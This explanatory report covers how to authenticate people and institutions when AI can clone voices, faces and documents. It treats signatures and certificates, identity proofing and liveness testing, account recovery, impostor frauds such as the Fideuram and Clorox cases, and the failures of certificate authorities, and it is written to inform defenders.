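# Trust anchors for authenticating people and institutions when AI can impersonate anyone

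## What a trust anchor is and what AI impersonation changes

Authentication means establishing that a person, an organisation or a message is what it appears to be. Every such check relies on something outside itself. A border officer accepts a traveller's name because it is in a passport, and accepts the passport because a particular government issued it. The checking stops there, because the officer doesn't ask the government to prove its own identity. The government is the trust anchor in this example. A trust anchor is a key, authority or relationship that someone accepts without further proof and from which they derive trust in everything else.

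People who know each other have usually relied on recognition as their trust anchor. A familiar voice on the telephone or turn of phrase in a letter served as proof because few people could imitate it well. AI systems can now easily imitate voices, faces, writing styles and documents, which makes recognition at a distance much less reliable. Checks based on a cryptographic key are affected far less, because a good imitation does not help an impostor compute the correct response without the key.

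### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair is two numbers, or sets of numbers, that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner's device uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message m, s = Sign(private key, m). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. In a sound scheme, every properly made signature passes, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a passing signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

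RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, works with remainders. In an example with small numbers, suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. If someone had changed the message to 5, the remainder would not match. A forger needs the private key, and finding it amounts to factoring 33 into 3 and 11. This is easy for 33, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in a useful time on today's computers, although algorithms weaken over the years.

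A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't identify the key's owner. That takes a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, organisation or web domain until a given date. Checking the certificate requires the issuer's public key, which may come with its own certificate from a higher issuer. The chain ends at the trust anchor, a public key that the checker's device already holds and accepts without further proof.

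Certificates are a type of credential, a signed statement that its holder can show to others. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023) calls credentials identity attestations and notes that different settings require different sets of them. For example, a bartender asks only for a driving licence, while a bank may want a password, an authentication app and a code sent by email.

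### One check from end to end

Suppose a company's treasurer gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the finance director and asks for an urgent transfer to an account the company has never paid. The company runs its own signing system. Its security office holds a private key and installed the matching public key on each staff laptop when it set up the laptop. That public key is the trust anchor, and the office is the issuer. When the finance director joined, the office checked the director's face against their passport, had the director's phone generate a key pair, and signed a certificate tying the new public key to the director's name and post. The certificate is the credential, the director is its holder, and the treasurer is the relying party, the one who acts on the result of checking the credential.

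Now the treasurer sends the director's phone a payment order with the amount, the receiving account and a fresh random number, and the phone signs it. The treasurer's laptop then verifies the order without using the caller's face or voice. It checks the certificate against the office's public key, then checks the signature on the order against the public key in the certificate. It also looks up whether the certificate is still valid and checks that the random number is the one it sent, so that an old signature cannot be reused.

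Every system of this sort performs five operations. In enrolment, the issuer decides who someone is and ties a key to them. In issuance, the issuer signs the credential and hands it over. In presentation, the holder shows the credential and proves they have the private key. Revocation invalidates a key or credential before it expires, for instance after a theft. Account recovery gives a new key or password to someone who has lost the old one. Cryptography protects presentation, but enrolment and account recovery depend on somebody's judgment about a person. An impostor who cannot forge the director's signature may therefore try to talk the help desk into issuing a new key. Enrolment over a video link is also open to the same faked faces as an ordinary video call.

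In a Sybil attack, another abuse of enrolment, one party poses as many separate people or nodes. The attacker has to get through enrolment many times but doesn't need to resemble anyone in particular. The attack does most harm where the number of participants matters, as in votes, petitions and systems in which members vouch for one another. Jain and colleagues recount an early experiment from 2020, in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators in the names of constituents. AI wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. The AI-written emails drew only 2 percent fewer replies.

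### Four questions that people confuse

A signature shows that the signer holds the key. To conclude that the signer is also the named person, you need to know that the issuer enrolled the right person and that the key has stayed under that person's control. For example, a thief with a director's unlocked phone can produce valid signatures in the director's name.

Whether the other party is human is also a separate question. A software agent with access to the director's key can produce signatures as valid as the director's own. A credential could in principle prove that its holder is human without revealing a name. Confirming that someone holds the right key, has the right name and is human does not show that they are honest, since a finance director who is embezzling from the company would pass all three checks.

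Much of the disagreement over identity systems comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The treasurer mostly needs to know whether the caller is the named person. Even confirming this will not protect the money if the account belongs to a swindler who has already deceived the real finance director.

### What the impostor can and cannot do

The impostor considered here is an AI agent or a criminal using one. It can imitate a particular person's voice, face, writing style and documents, keep up a long conversation and answer follow-up questions, and make thousands of attempts at little cost. However, it cannot sign with a private key it does not have.

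An attacker does not need to be rich to use any of the abilities on that list. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that a commercial voice-cloning service costs as little as $5 a month, and they made each of their clones from two recordings. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes 72 video call sessions in which a program replaced the face of a person at a webcam in real time and fed the result into the call through a virtual camera. The whole process ran on one machine with one graphics card.

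### How well people recognise imitations

Judging whether a voice belongs to a certain person is a different task from judging whether it is synthetic, and people's results on the two differ. Barrington and colleagues tested both on 604 people, using clones of 220 speakers. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person had spoken both. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real clip with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Like someone answering the phone at work, these listeners had not been warned about clones. The other 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real.

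In a larger experiment, clones fooled listeners less often, but listeners also recognized genuine voices less reliably. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to its source speaker 59% of the time and two genuine recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time. They wrongly matched two different speakers 26% of the time. So a listener who rejects every voice that sounds slightly off will reject the real person in nearly a third of cases. In most of the experiment's judgments, the listener could not name the speaker, and people do better with voices they know. The treasurer, who talks to the finance director every week, is probably harder to fool than these figures suggest.

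*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on single clips. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes overall and 61.3% of those from commercial services. They recognized only 64.1% of the genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells speech synthesis. The players had chosen to look for fakes and about half the clips were fake, so an unsuspecting listener would probably catch fewer.

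Other results vary widely around these. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy between 60% and 80% in a large share of published studies. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants listened to recordings of scam calls and classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than chance, though the sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much. Practice helps only a little. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen and then levelled off. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their accuracy.

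Fake video has become harder to spot. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimated 118 participants, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of people speaking. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven recent video generators. The same people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections, built mainly from swapped or animated faces. When one freely available generator worked from a still image of the speaker, participants called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real clips fake. Software did little better. The best of nine detectors ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

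These clips took minutes to generate, so they are better evidence about recorded messages than about live calls. An impostor on a live call would more likely swap faces. In the webcam sessions described above, participants caught 69.1% of the swaps made with FaceFusion, one of the two programs used. Feeling certain doesn't help either. The roughly 195 participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of fake videos and 79% of real ones, and reported practically the same confidence for both (3.56 and 3.57).

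Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran the closest text-based test to the treasurer's problem in *IMPersona*. They trained small open models on participants' own message histories, added a store of personal facts, and had the models chat with people who knew the participants. These acquaintances took the model for the real person in 44.44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best system that used only written instructions. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) was more sceptical about how well models imitate ordinary writers. An automatic detector never classified more than 55% of the imitations as human, and often classified fewer than 20% that way. However, the study tested models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, and a detector of machine text does not measure whether a colleague would notice the imitation.

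Even a listener who detects most voice clones is a poor safeguard. Suppose that one transfer request in a thousand comes from an impostor with a commercial voice clone, and that the treasurer performs like Müller and Choong's players. The treasurer would then object to 61.3% of the impostors and 35.9% of the genuine callers, so only about one objection in 590 would be justified. No office could work with that many false alarms. The impostor also needs to fool only one person. If each target independently misses the clone with probability 0.387, the chance that at least one of five targets misses it is 1 − 0.613⁵, or about 91%.

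### Three frauds

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows the reconstruction in Corriere della Sera, the message said technical problems prevented the parent bank from acting itself. A fraudster then telephoned to confirm the request, using the cloned voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally, and the chairman recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the chairman told his finance director to pay.

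The bank sent €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong. According to the sources behind Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), about €53 million came back and some €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The chairman seems to have been convinced because the voice was familiar. The finance director then received an authentic order from the real chairman, who meant it. A signature on that order would have passed every test, because the chairman had been deceived before he gave it.

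Il Post also recalls a 2024 case in which an employee in Hong Kong grew suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The employee was then invited to a video conference, where a fake of the firm's finance chief confirmed the request, and the firm lost $25 million. The employee accepted the video call because it seemed to be stronger evidence, although it came from the same source as the message.

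The largest of the three cases has yet to come to trial. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the accused targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and that the victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The approach typically began with a request for help with a "confidential financial transaction", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*. If the allegations are true, the case is an example of the low-cost, repeated attempts described in the threat model.

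### What the treasurer could check

While the caller is still on the line, the treasurer has options besides trusting the picture or hanging up. Each relies on a different trust anchor.

| Check | Anchor it rests on | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and face on the call | The treasurer's memory of the director | Recordings and cloning software |
| A question about shared work | Facts that few people know | Leaked mail, or a lucky guess |
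| The number on the display | The telephone companies that passed on the call | A falsified number |
| A confirming email | The mail provider and the company's domain | A lookalike domain or a stolen password |
| A call back to the number in the staff directory | The directory and the telephone network | Control of the number or the directory |
| A code word agreed in person | The earlier meeting | The code word |
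| Approval by a second manager | That manager's own, separate check | A second successful deception |
| A signature on the payment order | The security office's public key and its enrolment of the director | The private key, or a new one obtained through account recovery |

Adding checks helps only to the extent that their anchors are independent. If an impostor has a 40% chance of passing each of three independent checks, the chance of passing all three is 6.4%. The Fideuram chairman had three confirmations (a message, a call and a set of emails), but the fraudsters had started all of them, so the second and third added almost nothing to the first. The treasurer gains more from a single check that the treasurer starts, using a number, a key or a colleague that the caller did not supply.

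## Binding a person to a key: enrolment and account recovery

A signature on the payment order protects the treasurer only if the security office enrolled the right person. If the office mistakes an impostor for the finance director, it certifies the impostor's key under the director's name. The impostor's payment orders then pass every check on the treasurer's laptop.

A better signature scheme would not prevent fraudulent enrolment. If an attacker can forge a signature with probability f and enrol under someone else's name with probability p, the chance of succeeding by either route is at most f + p. Longer keys reduce f to practically zero but don't change p. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a holder prove a fact, such as being over 21, without revealing anything else. Larkin and DiResta (2026) point out in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* that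 the relying party still has to trust the process the issuer used to establish the fact.

### Remote identity proofing, step by step

Identity proofing is the part of enrolment in which the issuer establishes who the applicant is. Many issuers do it through the applicant's phone. The applicant photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and completes a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. The issuer's software compares the selfie with the photo on the document and looks up the applicant's details in a database. The phone then generates a key pair and sends the issuer the public key.

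The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set detailed rules for enrolment. They define three identity assurance levels. The first two allow remote identity checks, and the third requires a supervised session on site.

An image generator can produce a picture of a driving licence with any name and photo on it. An attacker can submit the file directly or print it and photograph the print. NIST requires the issuer to capture the document live and check that a physical card is present, which should stop a stored image. The software must also compare any barcode or machine-readable lines with the printed text. A system that complies can still accept 10% of forged documents and reject 10% of genuine ones.

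The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document checkers in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using identity documents from Maryland and California and forgeries supplied with the help of its investigators' laboratory. Five accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document. Only one system, made by Microblink, met every threshold. Microblink quotes the department's figures for it as 0.88% of forgeries accepted and 3.15% of genuine documents rejected.

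**The selfie.** An attacker with a convincing forged document may not need to imitate anyone's face, because the card can carry the victim's name next to the attacker's own photo, which the selfie will match. Comparing the selfie with the photo in the licensing authority's records would expose this, but NIST also accepts a comparison with the photo on the card. An attacker who applies repeatedly with the same face can be caught, because the issuer can search its earlier applicants for that face. The attacker can avoid a match by generating a new face for each application. If the document is real but stolen, the attacker instead swaps the victim's face onto their own in the selfie.

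NIST allows face-matching software to match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the right person at most once in 100. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a DHS test of 16 matchers with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten matchers met all of DHS's thresholds. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Only seven of the 16 had acceptable error rates against such impostors. A thief choosing among stolen licences would naturally pick one whose owner looks similar. A low false match rate offers little protection against a face swap, because a faithful copy of the victim's face ought to match.

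The **liveness test** checks for a presentation attack, in which someone holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. In an active test, the user has to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the image. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts get through.

DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the active systems and one passive system stopped enough attacks to meet the department's threshold. The passive one let through 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of genuine users. Biometric Update still considers the liveness results only slightly more encouraging than those for documents, because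 14 of the 18 systems did not stop enough attacks.

In a database match, the issuer checks the applicant's name, date of birth and an official number against records held by a government agency or a regulated data company. This confirms that the named person exists and catches carelessly invented identities, but it can't show that the applicant is that person, because an impostor can buy stolen personal data and enter the true details. NIST therefore forbids issuers to verify identity with questions about personal history. It also requires them to check death records and to prevent failed applicants from working out which details were correct.

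An impostor who has passed the earlier steps needs no further trick at key creation, because their own phone generates the key. If the issuer ties the key to the account in a later session, NIST requires it to confirm that the same person has returned, using either a code from the first session or a fresh biometric comparison. The impostor can also get a real person to do the proofing. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes an attacker who poses as a potential employer and collects an applicant's identity documents. If the victim completes the whole process for the supposed employer, the document, face and liveness are all genuine, but the key belongs to the attacker. NIST requires issuers to send a notice of each completed proofing to a validated address, which gives the victim a chance to object.

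### Video that never passed through a camera

The DHS liveness results concern attacks in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a file or live stream into the software at a point after the camera. The program in the webcam experiment described earlier did this by passing swapped faces into a video call through a virtual camera. The attacker needs no mask or screen, so the video lacks the glare and flat edges that may give those away.

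The latest revision of NIST's guidelines adds controls against injected and forged media. Issuers must use technical means to detect virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, and phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. They must also analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery, test the detection software on known fakes and genuine media, and send everything over an authenticated, encrypted channel. Encryption protects the data in transit, but it does little against an applicant who alters the video before their phone encrypts it.

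NIST recommends, but does not require, that issuers authenticate the camera or obtain a signed statement from the device about its condition. Such a statement would give the video its own trust anchor, normally a key controlled by the device's manufacturer. If an employee conducts the session live, NIST requires that the employee be trained to spot delays and mismatched skin tones, and that they give unpredictable instructions, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. These instructions make a face swap harder to sustain, but people in the webcam experiment often missed face swaps.

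NIST acknowledges that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to these attacks in some way and that its countermeasures will not stop all of them. It sets a maximum error rate for presentation attacks but not for injected video. Issuers have to measure how many forgeries their software misses and tell relying parties who ask. A company relying on remote proofing should ask for that number, since a good liveness score is little evidence that the software can detect injected video.

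### Signed chips and supervised visits

Reading a passport's chip allows software to check a signature instead of relying on someone to judge a picture. The chip holds the owner's details and photo, signed by the issuing state. A phone reads the data by radio, and software verifies the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the state's public key, which is the trust anchor. An image generator doesn't help an attacker here, because signing a false name or a different photo requires the state's private key. NIST classes evidence signed this way as "superior", its highest grade, if the credential issuer verifies the signature. An issuer that looks only at the passport's printed page has to treat it as a lower grade of evidence.

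The signature on a passport chip's data shows whose passport it is but not who is holding it. A thief can read a stolen passport, and copied data carries the same valid signature as the original. Some chips also contain a private key and can sign a fresh random number, which lets the issuer detect a copy but not a stolen passport. NIST notes that electronic passports, unlike digital wallets, cannot require the holder to unlock them, so the issuer still has to compare faces or use another method, such as posting a code to the holder's address. An attacker with a stolen passport and a good tool for injecting fake video into the face check could still pass, but would need a real passport, or the data from one, for each victim.

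NIST's third assurance level requires a supervised visit, where the issuer controls the camera. An employee watches the applicant, examines the face or fingers for materials such as putty and glue, and collects the biometric sample directly. The employee can watch over video from elsewhere, provided that the applicant uses a kiosk that the issuer controls and protects against tampering. Because the issuer controls the camera in both cases, an applicant can't use a face swap running on their own laptop. A skilled forger or a look-alike with stolen papers might still succeed. So might someone who bribes the employee, which is why NIST requires safeguards against collusion.

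### Account recovery as a second enrolment

Someone who has lost their phone can no longer use the key on it to prove who they are. The issuer has to decide again whether this person owns the account, and an impostor can also claim to have lost the phone. Careful checks at enrolment are wasted if recovering the account takes only a short call to a help desk.

The attack on Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, shows how little such a call may require. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023 an intruder called its help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant, and posed as an employee. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* recounts the calls from the court papers. The caller asked for a new password for the company's login service, and the agent said to connect to the company network first.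 "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller replied, according to a transcript quoted by Carrier Management (2025). The agent then reset the passwords for both the network and the login service.

The caller then said the second login factor was not working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls that day, agents repeated the resets and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The intruder used the account to find an employee in IT security and took over that person's account the same way. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within three hours but had to take its systems offline and halt manufacturing. It puts its losses at $380 million.

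Clorox says it had told the help desk never to reset a login without checking the caller's identity. From January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the account username and the name of the caller's manager. After a reset, they were supposed to email the employee and the manager. According to the suit, the agents did none of this. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

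If the transcripts are accurate, nobody compared the intruder's voice with anything, so the intruder did not need a cloned voice. The fallback question was also weak, because a manager's name is often on a public networking site. An AI caller could look up the name and place the same call to hundreds of companies.

NIST's 2025 rules would have stopped this caller. To recover an account protected by two login factors, NIST requires one of three things:

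- two recovery codes obtained in different ways, for instance one that the owner saved at enrolment and one sent to a registered address
- one recovery code plus a login factor that still works
- a repeat of the identity proofing

To recover an account at the highest level of both proofing and login security, the issuer must compare the person with the biometric sample from the original supervised visit. The issuer must notify the owner of every recovery. However, NIST leaves a gap by also letting issuers offer other recovery methods, including a conversation with staff, if they have analysed the risk and documented the method. The safety of a help desk that uses this exception depends on the quality of that analysis.

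New York's financial regulator has also pressed firms to tighten resets, although its guidance does not cover manufacturers like Clorox. In January 2024 it called reliance on email addresses for self-service password resets "unreasonably risky", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another alert, summarised by Mondaq, warned that callers to help desks were using voice-altering technology. The regulator went further in guidance issued on May 21, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). It recommended that firms change a user's second login factor only through an authorised process with strong identity verification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that these are best practices, not legal minimums.

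Some services avoid the problem by not offering account recovery. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the backup codes and the registered devices loses the account permanently. That is tolerable for a discussion site, but an employer can hardly lock out its finance director for good. NIST encourages people to register a second device or key in advance, which makes recovery necessary less often but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

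### What a false credential costs

No enrolment check is perfect, so it is useful to estimate how much an attacker must spend to beat one. Suppose each attempt costs c and passes with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. The average cost E is therefore c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p. If an attempt costs $2 and 1% of attempts pass, a false credential costs $200 on average. An attacker might spend more, because the chance of still having no credential is 37% after 100 attempts ($200) and 5% after 300 ($600).

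Suppose a remote system performs about as badly as NIST's rules allow, accepting 10% of forged documents and 7% of impostors' presentations. If the two errors are independent, an attacker who must beat both checks succeeds 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, a false credential then costs about $286 at $2 per attempt. With the best document checker and the best passive liveness test from the DHS trials, it would cost about $13,400. But a person who shows their own face beside a forged card only has to beat the document check, which lowers the cost under NIST's limits to $20. This is one reason NIST's second assurance level requires a further piece of evidence, such as a bank or phone account, unless the applicant has two strong documents or one superior one.

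Automation lowers c, the cost of an attempt. A program that generates the document, runs the face swap and fills in the form might cut c from $2 to 20 cents, which would reduce the average cost of a credential from $200 to $20. A supervised visit raises c because somebody has to travel, appear in person and risk arrest. If a stand-in charges $1,000 per visit and passes 1% of the time, each credential costs $100,000 on average. Sending a code by post to a verified address falls between the two. NIST considers it a reasonable deterrent to mass attacks because it slows the attacker, although a relative in the same house can still intercept the letter.

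The formula overestimates the attacker's cost if attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a forgery that fools a particular system can reuse the method, so later credentials cost closer to c than to c/p. Issuers can counter this by watching for bursts of similar applications and by hiring testers to find the weakness first, both of which NIST recommends.

An attack is profitable when the credential's value to the attacker, V, exceeds c/p, so the issuer has to keep p below c/V to make it unprofitable. The table uses assumed values to show how quickly that limit tightens.

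| What the credential gives access to | Value to the attacker | Highest safe p if an attempt costs $2 | Highest safe p if an attempt costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum account | $5 | 40% | Any |
| A loan | $5,000 | 0.04% | 20% |
| Authority over a company payment | $1 million | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

Almost any check will protect the forum account from an attacker who wants money, though one with a political motive may accept a loss. A document check alone is far too weak for the company payment if each attempt costs $2. Even the best checker in the DHS trials accepted 0.88% of forgeries, more than 4,000 times the safe rate. The company can raise c by requiring finance staff to appear in person for both enrolment and recovery. It can also lower V by limiting what a new key may authorise in its first few days, while notice of the change reaches the real director.

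## Certificate authorities: how they failed and what repaired them

An issuer that has to judge faces and documents will always accept some impostors. Certificate authorities (CAs), which sign certificates for websites, avoid most of this problem. They normally check that the applicant controls a certain web domain, which is the main fact a website needs to prove and one that a computer can test. The best-known failures happened at CAs that skipped this check or lost control of their signing systems.

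### How a browser accepts a website

Every browser relies on a root store, a list of CAs whose public keys it accepts as trust anchors. Suppose a customer opens bank.example. The site sends two certificates. The first ties the site's public key to the name bank.example and is signed with a CA's intermediate key. The second certifies the intermediate key and is signed with the CA's root key. The browser already holds the root's public key, so it can check the second certificate and then use it to check the first. It also checks the name, the dates and a fresh signature made with the site's private key. Because the CA uses the intermediate key for daily signing, it can keep its root key offline.

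To get its first certificate, the bank has to prove that it controls its domain. The CA sends the bank's software a random string, which the software publishes at an agreed address on the site or in the domain's DNS records, part of the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. If the CA finds the string there, it signs the certificate. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* credits Let's Encrypt, a CA that has issued free certificates since 2015, with automating this check on a mass scale. The check now takes less than a minute.

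The certificate shows that whoever holds the key controlled bank.example when the CA checked. It doesn't show that the holder is a bank. (Some certificates also give a company's legal name, which requires a separate check.)

This system is weak because any CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any domain. Even if the bank chooses its CA carefully, browsers will also accept a certificate for bank.example from any other CA on the list, however careless. Zeltser explains that the original design assumed CAs would not issue fraudulent certificates and browsers would honour revocations. There was also no public record of certificates, so the bank might never have learned of a false one.

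### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. The resulting attack reached some 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. Hurst, who consulted for DigiNotar in the 1990s, recalls in *From Chains to Trees* that anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War still surrounded its data centre, but physical barriers could not stop a network intrusion.

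According to the security firm Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, reached the network segment containing the CA servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), describes outdated software on the web servers, no antivirus protection on any server that the team examined and a single weak password that gave access to every CA server.

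DigiNotar noticed false certificates during a routine check on July 19, nine days after the first was issued. It revoked 128 of them immediately and about 200 more over the next ten days, and believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate covering all of Google's subdomains, which did not appear in its records. From August 4, someone used this certificate to pose as Google to users in Iran, probably exposing their email and passwords.

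An Iranian user exposed the attack in late August by posting a Chrome warning on a Google forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that Google's sites used, a protection that most other sites lacked. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, 50 days after the intruder created it.

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates, including some for Facebook, Skype and the CIA, but could not establish whether there were more. The intruder had taken over all eight CA servers and tampered with logs stored on them. DigiNotar's revocation service, which browsers could query by certificate serial number, made the problem worse by returning "good" for any number it had no record of. On September 1 Fox-IT changed that response to "revoked". Nobody could rely on any DigiNotar certificate now, and DigiNotar became the first CA that browsers removed entirely.

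### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar kept its records on machines that the intruder controlled, and nobody outside had a copy. In 2012, Google proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends several logs a pre-certificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt with the time and a commitment to add the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA then puts the receipts into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without proof of logging, and many browsers require receipts from at least two logs.

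If a log operator deleted an embarrassing entry, a structure called a Merkle tree would expose the deletion. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value. The log's software hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value is left. The operator signs and publishes that value, which would change if anyone changed or removed an old entry.

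The tree also makes it easy to prove that a certificate is in the log. The operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the top value from the certificate and these hashes. A log with n entries has about log₂ n levels, so a proof in a log of a billion certificates takes only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

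Logs accept false certificates as well as genuine ones, so someone has to check the entries. Domain owners can search for their names on sites such as crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo maintains, or pay a monitoring service to alert them.

In *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, Hardman argues that this leaves several gaps. An attacker can use a false certificate for up to a day before it appears in a log, and monitoring services vary widely in how well they inspect the entries. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. Browsers could detect this by checking their version against the one outside auditors see, but asking an auditor about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting, and no such scheme is in wide use. Hardman advocates a rival design, but the gaps are real. Requiring two receipts reduces the risk from a dishonest operator, since an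 attacker would normally need help from two operators.

### Symantec and the first evidence from the logs

On September 14, 2015, a CA owned by the American security company Symantec created a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and made it public within four days (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The pre-certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for only one day. A false certificate for Google issued by DigiNotar had lasted 50 days.

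Symantec investigated and admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

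On January 19, 2017, someone outside both companies reported more questionable certificates in a post to a public Mozilla newsgroup. Symantec first counted 127, but by March Google put the number at 30,000 or more, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations cause certificates to be issued and had not properly supervised those organisations.

Symantec was too large to remove overnight. Its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, and they accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, although busy sites inflated that figure. Google feared that a sudden removal would show people so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them, so it phased the removal over several versions of Chrome. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) began with certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory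 logging started, and set complete removal for October 2018, 21 months after the newsgroup post. Symantec sold its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert.

Some website owners objected when Google proposed this. One, who had already lost a cheap supplier when browsers removed another CA, StartCom, argued that removal punished innocent customers and that no Symantec certificate was likely to harm anyone. Nobody had shown that criminals used the 30,000 certificates, so the second point has some merit. But Symantec had twice undercounted its own errors by a wide margin, so Google could hardly rely on its assurance that the rest were harmless.

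### Entrust and the power to remove

Google withdrew Chrome's trust in Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, without any known break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced the decision on June 27, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google requires a CA to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and it judged that Entrust no longer did. The evidence came from public incident reports. Hours before the announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described persistent problems going back to 2020 and growing trouble with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust. Wilkinson's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), written on Entrust's behalf, said the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

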